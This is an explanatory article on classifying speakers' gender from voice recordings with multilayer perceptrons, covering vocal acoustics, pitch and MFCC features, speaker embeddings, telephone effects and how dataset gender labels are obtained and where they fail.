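# Classifying speakers by gender from their voices with multilayer perceptrons: accuracy, confounds, fairness and privacy

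## Sex, gender and the voice

A voice gender classifier is a program that labels a recording of someone speaking as "male" or "female". A common design first reduces the recording to numbers that describe pitch, resonance and similar properties, then feeds them to a multilayer perceptron, a neural network of fully connected layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a nonlinear function.

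The program learns from a training set, a collection of labelled recordings that the developer uses to adjust it. The developer holds back a second collection, the test set, and uses it only to check the result. Accuracy is the share of test recordings for which the program's output matches the label. Published accuracies tend to be high. In *Speech After Gender* (2024), Netzorg, Cote and colleagues trained two classifiers on VCTK, a public collection of English speech. The classifiers reached 99.1% and 97.0% accuracy on VCTK's test portion.

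Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, though, and it isn't obvious what the labels stand for.

### Three meanings of "gender"

Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, genitals and, most relevant to speech, the size of the larynx and the vocal tract above it. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. Perceived gender is the gender a listener guesses from the voice.

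Strangers on the phone might say "madam" to a nonbinary person who was born male, went through a male puberty and later trained their voice. This person's sex is male, their gender identity is nonbinary, and their perceived gender is female. A classifier that outputs only "male" or "female" can match their sex or their perceived gender, but not their gender identity.

Speech researchers often don't say whether they mean sex or gender. In *Beyond the Binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech and sex or gender published between 2013 and 2023 at Interspeech, a large annual speech conference. About 74% of the papers did not define gender and 80% did not distinguish it from sex. Twelve dealt with "automatic gender recognition". Sanchez and colleagues reject that name because they think the only way to know someone's gender is to ask, so these systems assign a gender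 rather than recognise it.

The objection is compatible with accuracies of 97% and up. Sex, identity and perceived gender match for most people, so a program that has learned to detect bodily differences will usually get identity right as well. The objection concerns people for whom they differ, and average accuracy on a test set with few such people gives almost no information about how well the program classifies them.

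### Vocal folds and vocal tract

Vowels and other voiced sounds start in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The number of vibrations per second is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. Longer and thicker folds generally vibrate more slowly. The resulting buzz passes through the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened frequencies are the tract's resonances, or formants, numbered upwards from the lowest. Speakers shift the formants by moving the tongue, lips and jaw, which is how they make the different vowels in "meet" and "met" from the same buzz.

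Phoneticians call this account source-filter theory. The source and the filter are largely independent. For example, a singer can sing a rising scale on a single vowel by changing how fast the vocal folds vibrate while the vocal tract keeps roughly the same shape.

The simplest model of the tract is a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. At the closed end the air cannot move back and forth, so the pressure swings are largest there. At the open end the pressure stays close to that of the surrounding air. A standing wave meets both conditions only if the length of the tube, L, is one quarter of the wavelength, or three quarters, or five quarters, and so on. The possible wavelengths are therefore 4L/(2n − 1) for n = 1, 2, 3 and upwards. Dividing the speed of sound, c, by the wavelength gives the resonances:

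F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

The speed of sound, c, is about 350 m/s in warm, moist air. At that speed, a vocal tract of 17.5 cm, roughly the length of an adult man's, has its first resonance at 350 / (4 × 0.175) = 500 Hz and its next two at 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. A tract of 14.5 cm, nearer to an adult woman's, has its first resonance at 350 / (4 × 0.145), or about 603 Hz, and its next two at about 1,810 and 3,017 Hz. Every resonance is 21% higher in the shorter tract because 17.5 is 21% more than 14.5.

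Neighbouring resonances lie c/2L apart, so a researcher can estimate the length of a vocal tract from the spacing of its formants. Hope, Ward and Lilley did this for thirteen nonbinary speakers in *Nonbinary American English speakers encode gender in vowel acoustics* and got an average length of 15.1 cm.

The model agrees fairly well with measured speech. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, a study of the effects of smoking on the voice, gives an average third formant of 2,512 Hz for men reading aloud and 2,764 Hz for women. By the formula, these correspond to tubes of 17.4 and 15.8 cm. The match is partly luck, since a real tract is not a uniform tube and its length changes when, for example, the speaker spreads the lips, which shortens it and raises all the formants.

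### Typical pitch, and how far the groups overlap

In *Pitch distributions in a very large corpus of spontaneous Finnish speech*, Lennes and Toivola (2023) analysed recordings of 8,197 people talking freely into an app. They found each speaker's pitch mode, the value around which that person's pitch measurements cluster most densely. The table gives the median of these modes by self-reported gender. A semitone is a twelfth of an octave, or a step of about 6% in frequency.

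| Age | Female (Hz) | Male (Hz) | Difference (semitones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 237 | 239 | −0.2 |
| 11–20 | 208 | 110 | 11.0 |
| 21–30 | 192 | 101 | 11.1 |
| 31–40 | 178 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 41–50 | 167 | 97 | 9.5 |
| 51–60 | 163 | 98 | 8.9 |
| 61–70 | 162 | 101 | 8.2 |
| 71–80 | 164 | 112 | 6.6 |

Up to age ten, boys and girls have practically the same pitch. Among adults, the difference between men and women is widest in the twenties, at a little under an octave, and shrinks to about half an octave by the seventies.

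The absolute values depend a good deal on who speaks and how. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical pitch of 223 Hz for women in their twenties and 124 Hz for men up to about sixty, based on recordings of 12,901 Icelanders. The Finnish averages for people in their twenties are nearly 20 Hz lower for both sexes, but the Icelanders were reading aloud, and the two teams processed their recordings differently. Lennes and Toivola cite a review of twenty countries in which national averages for adults aged 20 to 40 ranged from 202 to 267 Hz for women and from 113 to 154 Hz for men.

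Loudness also affects pitch. *Gender and age based f0-variation in the German Plapper Corpus* (Weirich, Duran and Jannedy, 2024) describes an earlier German survey of more than 2,400 people aged 40 to 79, in which women averaged 169 Hz in a conversational voice and 198 Hz in a "classroom" voice, while men averaged 112 and 130 Hz.

Estimates differ on how much individual men's and women's voices overlap. Gisladottir and colleagues cite a gap of about five standard deviations between the male and female averages. (On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) A cut-off halfway between averages that far apart would put fewer than one speaker in a hundred on the wrong side.

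Men's and women's pitch appear to overlap much more in the smoking study. Its men averaged 123 Hz when reading aloud and its women 189 Hz, with standard deviations of 28 and 29 Hz. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a cut-off at 156 Hz lies (189 − 123) / (28 + 29), or about 1.16, standard deviations from each average and puts about 12% of each group on the wrong side. The same calculation for the study's phone interviews gives 31%, but that figure deserves little trust. The men's third formant measured higher than the women's, the reverse of what vocal tract length predicts, so the software probably analysed telephone sound poorly.

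In decent recordings of ordinary adults, classifying by pitch alone probably misplaces between 1% and 12% of speakers. Nonbinary speakers' average pitches can fall between the typical ranges for men and women or well within either one. The thirteen nonbinary speakers whom Hope and colleagues recorded had average pitches from 118 to 224 Hz.

Listeners judge a speaker's gender only partly by pitch. Hope and colleagues cite an analysis in which pitch accounted for 41.6% of the variation in how male or female a voice sounded. Formants account for some of the rest, as does the consonant "s", which women on average pronounce with more of its energy at high frequencies.

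### What hormones change, and what they don't

Testosterone at puberty lengthens and thickens the vocal folds. The male larynx also moves lower in the neck, which lengthens the vocal tract. In the Finnish data, the typical pitch of men in their twenties is about 15 semitones, or well over an octave, below that of boys up to ten. *Acoustics of children's speech* reports that male and female voices begin to separate in both pitch and formants at around age 11, and that the separation is complete at around 15.

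Girls' voices also drop at puberty, by several semitones. *Speaking fundamental frequency in pubescent female choristers* tracks this change in 101 singers aged 8 to 16. In *Seven and up*, Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) measured the voices of men filmed every seven years from age 7 to 56 for a British television documentary. The men's pitch fell sharply at puberty, but the differences between individuals had emerged before then and remained stable through adulthood.

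Oestrogen does not undo the effects of testosterone on the voice. Pitch depends on the length, mass and tension of the vocal folds, and taking oestrogen after puberty does not shorten the folds or shrink the cartilage that holds them. A trans woman who starts feminising hormones as an adult therefore keeps the pitch she had and, as Netzorg and colleagues point out, needs surgery or voice training to change it. Testosterone usually deepens the voices of trans men who take it, even in adulthood. According to Sanchez and colleagues, the people whose voices testosterone has lowered include most cisgender men (men who were also classed as male at birth), many trans men, some trans women and many nonbinary people.

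Pitch keeps changing with age after that. In Iceland, women's pitch falls by about 0.8 Hz a year until sixty and then levels off, while men's holds steady until sixty and then rises by about 0.6 Hz a year. Researchers have often attributed the fall in women to menopause. Weirich and colleagues doubt this and suspect a cultural cause, because most of the drop among their 1,522 German speakers came early. Women aged 36 to 55 spoke about 15 Hz lower than those aged 16 to 35, and women over 55 only another 2 Hz lower. In the Finnish figures, too, pitch falls fastest before fifty, so menopause can't be the whole explanation. But all three surveys compare people of different ages at roughly one point in time, so the same pattern would appear if the younger women had always spoken higher than the older women did at their age.

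### Language, habit and training

Comparisons between countries give better evidence for the influence of culture. Weirich and colleagues cite work in which the pitch difference between women and men was larger in German than in Swedish, because Swedish women spoke lower than German women. The Swedish women also rated themselves as less feminine. Within Germany, speakers of either gender who rated themselves as more feminine had slightly higher voices, by 1.5 Hz per point on a seven-point scale. That is 9 Hz from one end of the scale to the other, compared with the model's difference of 77 Hz between young women and young men.

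Anatomy explains most of the pitch gap between men and women. In *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, a study of British English speakers, women's pitch was 1.8 times men's, while men's vocal folds are about 1.6 times as long as women's. The remainder may come from other features of the folds or from the way people choose to speak. Both sexes raised their pitch when asked to sound more feminine and lowered it when asked to sound more masculine, but they stayed within the usual range for their sex. They raised it about three times as far as they lowered it. Adults already speak near the bottom of their own pitch range, so they have little room to go lower.

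Speakers can raise their pitch well above its usual level. Sydney Voice Lab's *Acoustic analysis normative data reference sheet* (2025) lists a full pitch range of 78 to 698 Hz for men and 139 to 1,108 Hz for women, from a study of people with voice or singing training. The two ranges overlap by more than two octaves.

People also adjust their voices to their audience. In *Conveying Gender Through Speech* (Ross, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), seven trans men read aloud to different imagined listeners and used a lower and narrower pitch range when the imagined listener was a stranger.

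Speakers can also control their formants, for example by moving the tongue forward or spreading the lips. Hope and colleagues looked for signs of this in their nonbinary speakers, after correcting for vocal tract length. Pitch was not significantly correlated with the speakers' ratings of their own gender, but some vowel formants were. In the vowel "o", for instance, the second formant was lower in speakers who rated themselves as more male. The finding is tentative, because the study had only thirteen speakers and tested 126 correlations (21 acoustic measures against six gender ratings). Eleven were significant, and about six would be expected to be significant by chance.

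Deliberate training can change a voice much more. Netzorg and colleagues recorded three trans-feminine voice teachers who set pitch, resonance and vocal "weight" (roughly, how heavy or buzzy the voice sounds) separately to low, medium or high, giving 27 possible combinations. Two of the teachers produced all 27, and the third left out two to avoid strain. For each teacher, the output of the two classifiers that had done so well on VCTK ranged from almost certainly female to almost certainly male.

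## Turning a recording into acoustic features

A multilayer perceptron takes a fixed number of inputs, but recordings vary in length and contain far more numbers than a small network can use. Six seconds of speech measured 16,000 times a second gives 96,000 numbers, and nearly all of them would change if the speaker started a hundredth of a second later. Developers therefore reduce each recording to acoustic features, which ideally differ between speakers but stay much the same from one sentence to the next.

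The usual choices are pitch measurements, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (a compact description of the spectrum) and embeddings from a larger neural network.

### From sound wave to spectrum

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so a recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a textbook chapter, gives the common rates as 16,000 samples a second for microphone speech and 8,000 for telephone speech, because phone networks transmit only frequencies below 4,000 Hz.

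The program then cuts the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame holds 400 samples. Six seconds of speech yields about 600 frames. Frames are short because the next step assumes the sound is steady within each one.

Cutting leaves abrupt edges, which act like clicks and smear energy across the spectrum. To soften them, the program multiplies each frame by a window that fades in and out. The widely used Hamming window multiplies sample n of a frame of L samples by

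w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn / L)

which is 0.08 at the edges and 1 in the middle.

Next, the discrete Fourier transform splits the frame into waves of different frequencies. For a frame of N samples x(0) to x(N − 1), it computes

X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

The size of X(k) is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles within the frame. One cycle per 25-millisecond frame is 40 Hz, so the spectrum has a value every 40 Hz. Most programs keep the sizes and discard the phases (where in its cycle each wave starts). In a vowel, the spectrum has narrow peaks at the fundamental frequency and its multiples, the harmonics. The spacing of these peaks reflects the pitch, and their heights trace a smoother outline called the envelope. The humps in the envelope are the formants.

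After computing features for every frame, the program summarises them over the whole recording, for example by their mean and standard deviation. The Becker dataset has 20 such summary features for each recording. Summarising discards the order of the frames, but this seems to have little effect on accuracy when classifying gender. Levitan, Mishra and Bangalore, in *Automatic Identification of Gender from Speech*, gave one classifier the full sequence of pitch values and another only their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. On whole recordings, the summary gave slightly higher accuracy, 93.3% against at most 92.4%. The sequence was more accurate by up to two percentage points on clips of one to two seconds.

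### Tracking pitch by autocorrelation

Many pitch trackers work on the samples directly. In each frame, the tracker compares the wave with a copy of itself delayed by some number of samples, the lag τ. It multiplies each sample by its delayed counterpart, adds up the products and divides by the total at lag zero:

r(τ) = Σ x(n) x(n + τ) / Σ x(n)²

When the lag equals one period of the voice, the wave's crests line up with those of its shifted copy, and the correlation r peaks. At 16,000 samples a second, a peak at a lag of 80 samples means the wave repeats 16,000 / 80 = 200 times a second, so the pitch is 200 Hz.

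But a wave that repeats every 80 samples also repeats every 160, so r also has a peak at lag 160. A tracker that picks that peak reports 100 Hz, an octave too low. Young men speak nearly an octave lower than young women, so this error can put a typical woman's measured pitch in the typical male range.

A few frames with the wrong pitch won't necessarily change the classifier's output. The simplest classifier that Levitan and colleagues tried compares a speaker's mean pitch with the averages for men (135.9 Hz) and women (200.1 Hz) and picks the nearer one, so its cut-off is 168 Hz. If a woman speaks at a steady 200 Hz and the tracker halves her pitch in a third of the frames, her mean drops to 167 Hz and the classifier labels her male. Her median would stay at 200 Hz until half the frames were wrong, but a single wrong frame would lower her minimum to 100 Hz.

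*Accurate Short-Term Analysis of the Fundamental Frequency and the Harmonics-to-Noise Ratio* (Boersma, 1993) describes the pitch estimation method in Praat, the speech analysis program that Levitan and colleagues used. The method reduces octave errors in several ways. One source of error is windowing, which shrinks the peaks at long lags and can push the pitch estimate too high. In Boersma's example, a 140 Hz wave with a strong formant at 280 Hz, the tallest peak after windowing corresponds to the formant. Dividing r by the window's autocorrelation corrects this.

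With that correction, the peaks of a perfectly periodic wave are all equally tall, so to favour the shortest lag, the program by default subtracts 0.01 from a peak's height for every doubling of the lag. It then looks for the best path through the candidates in all frames, penalizing large jumps in pitch between neighbouring frames. This usually removes an isolated octave error, which requires two such jumps, but it is less likely to correct a long stretch at the wrong octave, which requires hardly any.

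Boersma tested the method on a steady 206 Hz tone with noise at a hundredth of the tone's power. With a penalty of 0.001 per doubling, the method put 40% of frames at 103 Hz, half the true frequency. Raising the penalty to 0.003 reduced this to 10%, and the path search removed the errors altogether. Boersma warns against expecting such good results on real speech, which is less steady. The University of Amsterdam's Praat manual page *pitch analysis by raw autocorrelation* now recommends a filtered version of the method for speech.

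Noise remains a problem for simpler pitch trackers. *Harmonic Summation-Based Robust Pitch Estimation in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2025) reports that autocorrelation methods frequently make octave errors in background noise. *Robust Pitch Estimation and Tracking for Speakers Based on Subband Encoding* (2026) gives an example in which a woman's voice is about three times as powerful as the babble behind it. The trackers also picked up the babble, so they found pitch at moments when she was producing no voiced sound.

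Creaky voice, the low rattle that many people produce at the ends of sentences, makes pitch hard to measure even in a quiet room, because the vocal folds vibrate slowly and often irregularly. Boersma measured his own creak at 16 Hz with his method, but the method needs a window of three periods, which at 16 Hz is nearly 190 milliseconds. Ordinary pitch can change considerably in that time. Users therefore tend to set a higher minimum, such as 75 Hz, for which 40 milliseconds suffice. The tracker then either treats a 16 Hz creak as unvoiced or reports a higher value that happens to fit. A woman who creaks a lot may thus get a much lower mean pitch under one setting than under another.

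### Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) describe the envelope of the spectrum and leave out most information about pitch. Engineers adopted them for speech recognition, where the shape of the vocal tract helps identify the vowel and the speaker's pitch mostly interferes.

The computation starts from the spectrum of a frame and regroups it by the mel scale, on which equal steps sound equally large to listeners:

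mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f / 700)

On the mel scale, the step from 100 to 200 Hz is 133 mels, but the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz is only 24. A bank of overlapping triangular filters, equally spaced in mels, adds up the energy in each band. In an example from Aalto University's *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)*, twenty filters cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, with centres about 100 Hz apart at the bottom and nearly 1,000 Hz apart at the top. The filters keep the broad outline of the spectrum, with most detail where the lower formants lie, and blur the individual harmonics. At the bottom of the range, the harmonics of a 200 Hz voice are further apart than the filters, so the blurring is incomplete and a trace of pitch can survive.

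The program then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which compresses large differences but preserves the pattern across bands. The logarithm also turns multiplication into addition, so if the speaker moves closer and every band's energy quadruples, every logarithm rises by 1.39. A microphone that boosts certain bands likewise adds a constant to each of their logarithms. These constants stay in the features, which therefore depend on the microphone as well as the speaker.

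Neighbouring bands still carry much the same information. A cosine transform separates it into less correlated numbers. Ahmad, Fiaz and colleagues (2016), in *Gender Identification using MFCC for Telephone Applications*, give the formula for k filters with energies m₁ to m_k:

C_i = √(2/k) Σ ln(m_j) cos(πi(j − 0.5) / k)

C₁ contrasts the low bands with the high ones, C₂ contrasts the middle with both ends, and later coefficients capture increasingly fine ripples. A change in overall loudness adds the same constant to every logarithm, which affects only C₀ because the cosine patterns for the other coefficients each sum to zero. Programs typically keep only the first 12 or 13 coefficients, which discards the fine ripple that the harmonics leave in the spectrum. Many also include the coefficients' changes from frame to frame.

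A shorter vocal tract shifts the whole spectral envelope upwards in frequency, which is useful for gender classification. But changing from one vowel to another also moves the formants, so MFCCs from a very short clip depend heavily on what the person said.

### Speaker embeddings

Engineers specify every step in computing pitch and MFCCs, whereas a neural network learns to compute a speaker embedding by training on a task they choose. In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) trained x-vector networks on about 1.09 million recordings of 5,994 speakers. The first five layers process the energies from a filter bank, up to 15 neighbouring frames at a time. A pooling layer then computes the mean and standard deviation of each of 1,500 outputs over all frames, which turns a recording of any length into 3,000 numbers. The final layer has one output per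 training speaker, and training adjusts the weights so that the correct speaker gets the highest output. After training, the developers use the output of the first layer after pooling, between 128 and 768 numbers in this study, as the embedding and discard the later layers.

The network is trained without gender labels, but identifying a voice as a woman's rules out a large share of the 5,994 candidates at once, and pitch and vocal tract length help tell any two speakers apart. A network that did not use these cues would do worse at its task. For the same reason, removing gender information from an embedding tends to make it worse for recognising speakers.

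Embeddings also capture other information. A small MLP given only the x-vectors identified the recording session, out of more than 800, about 45% of the time. Its accuracy for gender was close to 99%, but that figure is probably too high for unfamiliar voices. The data came from only 62 speakers, 49 of them men, and Raj and colleagues describe splitting the recordings 90/10 without mentioning whether any speakers appeared in both parts.

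Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, ran a stricter test. Their network had no speaker labels either. It learned to give similar embeddings to two altered clips of the same recording and dissimilar embeddings to clips of different recordings. On 1,121 speakers who were absent from training, a linear classifier got gender right 89.7% of the time and an MLP 91.0%. About 80% of the speakers were male, so always answering "male" would score roughly 80%. The classifiers made about half as many errors as that guess would, which is a real improvement but much less impressive than the 91% figure alone suggests.

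Netzorg and colleagues tested two classifiers on voice teachers. Both took speaker embeddings as input, and their outputs moved towards "female" as pitch or resonance rose. Different combinations of pitch and resonance produced similar outputs.

### The three inputs on the same recordings

Levitan and colleagues compared pitch with MFCCs on 4,520 recordings of calls to an automated telephone service. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. Two annotators labelled each caller's perceived gender. The table gives the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds its inputs.

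| Speech used | Pitch | MFCCs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 90.0% | 67.8% | 91.3% |
| 1 s | 89.4% | 77.2% | 91.1% |
| 2 s | 92.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 2.5 s | 93.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| Whole recording | 93.3% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

Men made up 64% of the speakers, so with half a second of speech the MFCCs were barely more accurate than always guessing "male". Averaging over more sounds presumably cancels out the differences between vowels. On whole recordings, which averaged about six seconds, pitch and MFCCs were effectively tied, since the half-point gap between them amounts to about two of the roughly 450 test recordings. The cut-off on mean pitch alone reached 87.2%. Pitch also transferred well to another language, with a logistic regression trained on two seconds of English speech scoring 92.1% on German recordings, compared with 92.3% after training on German.

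Pitch also matters most to human listeners. In *Acoustic Characterization and Machine Prediction of Perceived Masculinity and Femininity in Adults*, Chen, Togneri and colleagues (2021) had 25 to 30 listeners rate the voices of 225 speakers. Mean pitch best predicted how masculine the men sounded and how feminine the women sounded. Measures related to vocal tract length, including the third and fourth formants, were as a group the second-best predictor.

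Embeddings generally beat MFCCs, by a margin that depends on the recordings. *HPP-Voice* (Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) compared MFCCs with 14 embedding models on recordings of Hebrew speakers counting aloud in a laboratory. It reports the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. The AUC ranged from 0.92 for MFCCs to 0.98 for WavLM, a large network trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech and ignore added noise.

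On TIMIT, a collection of read American English, the gap between MFCCs and WavLM embeddings almost disappears. *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings* (Yang, Thebaud and Dehak, 2025) reports 98.81% accuracy for an MLP with WavLM embeddings and cites 98.60% for an MLP with MFCCs, a difference of about four of the 1,680 test recordings. On VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube clips, the paper cites 97.76% for x-vectors and reports up to 99.81% for WavLM.

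In that study, the choice of recordings affected accuracy more than the choice of features. With the same WavLM embeddings, an MLP scored 100% on a collection with five test speakers and about 91% on Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves and report their own details. Yang and colleagues suspect that the self-reported labels partly explain the lower score. None of these experiments compared pitch, MFCCs and embeddings on the same recordings, so the ranking of all three rests on pairwise comparisons.

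### Breathing, without any pitch

If the spectral envelope alone carries information about gender, a classifier should work to some extent on sounds without pitch. In *Vocal Breath Sound Based Gender Classification*, Solanki, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2022) tested this on the breathing of 106 people, some healthy and some with asthma, recorded in a hospital. They computed 13 MFCCs per frame and summarised each by its mean, median, mode and standard deviation, giving 52 inputs. They divided the people into five groups, balanced by gender, and kept the training and test sets separate.

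Average accuracy was between 73% and 80%, depending on the method for selecting breath segments, compared with about 50% for guessing. A larger network that received an image of the mel spectrum over time did no better, at 77%. The vocal tract shapes the noise of turbulent breath much as it shapes the buzz of the vocal folds, which probably explains part of the result. Men and women may also differ in how fast or how loudly they breathe.

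Accuracy varied widely around the averages. For one group of 21 people, it was only 53% to 66% in every version of the experiment. With three-second clips, the network labelled 78 of that group's 102 male clips "female". A few people who breathe unusually can greatly lower accuracy in a group this small, so the study shows that breath contains some information about gender but gives only a rough idea of how much.

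### What a telephone line removes

Telephone speech loses everything above 4,000 Hz, including much of the energy in "s". It can also lose the fourth formant of a speaker with a short vocal tract. By the tube formula, this resonance is at 3,500 Hz for a 17.5 cm tract but at about 4,220 Hz, above the cutoff, for a 14.5 cm tract. Software set to find four formants in every voice may then mislabel the ones that remain, which may explain the implausible formants in the smoking study's phone interviews.

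Phone calls degrade MFCCs in a different way. The top five of Aalto University's twenty filters are centred above 4,000 Hz and would be almost empty on a phone call. A classifier trained on microphone speech would then receive coefficients unlike any in its training data. The standard remedy is to reduce all recordings to the telephone's sampling rate before training, which discards the upper frequencies from all of them.

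Pitch is more robust, even though traditional phone lines also cut frequencies below about 300 Hz, which removes the fundamental of almost every adult voice. If a 200 Hz voice's harmonics at 400, 600 and 800 Hz get through, the wave still repeats 200 times a second, so autocorrelation can find the period. This fits the 93.3% that Levitan and colleagues got from pitch alone on telephone calls.

Results on phone speech vary widely even with similar features. Ahmad and colleagues used MFCCs from Korean telephone speech and got 74.2% from their best MLP, but 90.1% from a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin. Both classifiers had the same kind of input, so the telephone or the MFCCs alone can't explain the MLP's low score.

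## Where the labels "male" and "female" come from

Besides acoustic features, a developer needs a label for every recording. The label can come from the speaker, from public information about the speaker, from someone who listens to the recording, or from another classifier. Accuracy is measured against these labels, so if two classifiers both score 97%, one may be matching how speakers describe themselves while the other matches how listeners perceive them.

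### Asking the speaker

Only speakers can report their own gender identity, but their answers depend on the options they are given. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers, lets contributors skip the question and at first offered "male", "female" and "other". According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice*, Mozilla chose these options because most other organisations used them and because gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence in many of the places where volunteers record. In February 2024 Mozilla renamed the field "Sex or Gender" and changed the options to "female/feminine", "male/masculine", "intersex", "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say".

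Common Voice contributors pick one label. A trans woman might choose "female/feminine" or "transgender", or "male/masculine" if she takes the question to be about sex. Accuracy on Common Voice therefore measures agreement with a mixture of sex and gender identity.

The change also erased information, because Mozilla reset every "other" to "no information" to avoid assuming why people had chosen it. Release statistics from Common Voice (2022) show that 2% of English clips, or roughly 43,000, were labeled "other". Two years after the change, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 557 English clips under "transgender" or "non-binary", from 28 of 99,724 speakers. Most people who had chosen "other" presumably never updated their profiles.

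About 78% of the English speakers have no gender label, though they recorded only 39% of the clips. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of the Pashto speakers are unlabelled, too many to tell whether the collection is balanced. People who expect trouble from answering are probably more likely to skip the question, so the labelled speakers are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Looking the speaker up

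Developers can take labels for public figures from biographies. For *VoxCeleb*, Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) gathered YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities and took each one's gender from Wikipedia. Accuracy on these labels measures agreement with the public record, which reflects a person's gender identity only as far as they have made it public.

Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, used pronouns instead. They wanted to translate English talks into Italian and French, where "I've never been there" takes a different form for a man and a woman. They labelled 2,294 TED speakers by reading their profiles on the TED website, which used "he" for 1,569 and "she" for 725. They left out the few speakers with "they", partly because human translators had not rendered it consistently in the training data. The labels record which gendered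 words a speaker accepts, which is what matters for translation. Gaido and colleagues stress that this need not match the speaker's identity.

Names are a weaker clue, because some, such as Camille and Dominique in French, are given to both men and women. *ParsVoice* (2025), a collection of Persian audiobooks, bases its gender analysis on the narrators' names. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) describes the same approach for French audiobooks, with a check of the voice in uncertain cases.

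Hechmi, Ngo Trong and colleagues (2021), in *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition*, checked how often biographical labels are wrong. They looked up the speakers of VoxCeleb and its larger successor in Google's Knowledge Graph, DBpedia and Wikidata. The three databases agreed on the gender of 5,536 of the 7,365 people, and VoxCeleb's label differed from theirs in 42 of those cases. One of the 42 was a trans woman labelled "female" in VoxCeleb and "transgender female" in the databases, which is not really an error. The other 41 make up 0.7% of the 5,536 people.

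The true error rate could well be higher. Hechmi and colleagues had to exclude the 1,829 people for whom the databases conflicted or lacked data, and these probably include the harder cases, such as celebrities with namesakes. DBpedia also extracts its data from Wikipedia, the source of VoxCeleb's labels, so the comparison can miss errors that both took from Wikipedia.

### Listening to the recording

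When annotators label speakers by ear, as in the telephone calls that Levitan and colleagues used, accuracy measures agreement with the annotators. If they hear a trans woman as a man, a classifier that labels her "male" is counted as correct. Sanchez and colleagues argue that such labels should be described in datasets as perceived gender.

Listeners can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. In *Moving towards non-binary gender Identification via analysis of system errors*, Ellis, Goetze and Christensen (2023) used recordings from VoxCeleb, Common Voice and TIMIT to build a system that feeds speaker embeddings into a small neural network and reached 99.29% accuracy. They then asked 18 people to place voices on a slider from "male" to "female", using 408 clips that the system got wrong and 100 that it got right. Most people rated only some of the clips, so each clip got just under five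 ratings on average.

For the misclassified clips, 94.5% of the ratings fell on the same side as the label, compared with 97.9% for the others. So most of these clips were the classifier's mistakes, on voices that people find fairly easy to classify. But on ten clips every listener disagreed with the label and, since there are only two categories, agreed with the classifier. Either the label is wrong or the speaker's gender is not the one people hear, although some of the ten may be due to chance because each clip had so few ratings.

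Ellis and colleagues put more weight on disagreement among the listeners, which they measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.44 for the correctly classified clips and 0.10 for the misclassified ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 94.5%. If listeners match the label that often and err independently, two of them will agree on about 90% of clips (0.945² + 0.055²). With equal numbers of male and female clips, kappa would then be about 0.79. A value near 0.1 could arise if nearly all the clips had the same label, but Ellis and colleagues don't report the split. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that people can't agree on these voices.

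Listeners rated their confidence on a second slider, which moved automatically towards zero as the first approached the middle. Some listeners moved the second slider by hand to rate a voice as exactly halfway between male and female with full confidence. An annotator who must choose between two labels cannot record that judgement. Brandon Merritt, whose listening study AIP (the American Institute of Physics) reported on, likewise warns that fixed options such as "man", "woman" and "don't know" may have obscured what listeners in earlier studies heard.

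### Using another classifier

Labeling millions of recordings by ear is too expensive. *RadioTalk* (2019) describes a collection of talk radio with 31.1 million speaker turns (stretches of uninterrupted speech by one person), in which the processing software supplied the gender labels. When software supplies the labels, a new classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with that software, so a classifier that repeats the software's errors will score higher than one that corrects them.

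Errors in machine-made labels can also distort the statistics that researchers compute from them. In the radio collection, female voices made up 27.3% of studio speech and 32.6% of telephone speech, which the paper takes as a sign that callers are more evenly mixed than hosts. But suppose the true share is 27.3% in both, and the program mislabels 12% of callers of either gender. It will then report a female share of

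0.273 × 0.88 + 0.727 × 0.12 = 32.7%

because there are more male voices to mislabel. An error rate of 12% is plausible on telephone speech, where classifiers have scored anywhere from 74% to 95%. The difference between callers and hosts may be real, but the labels can't settle it without a check by hand.

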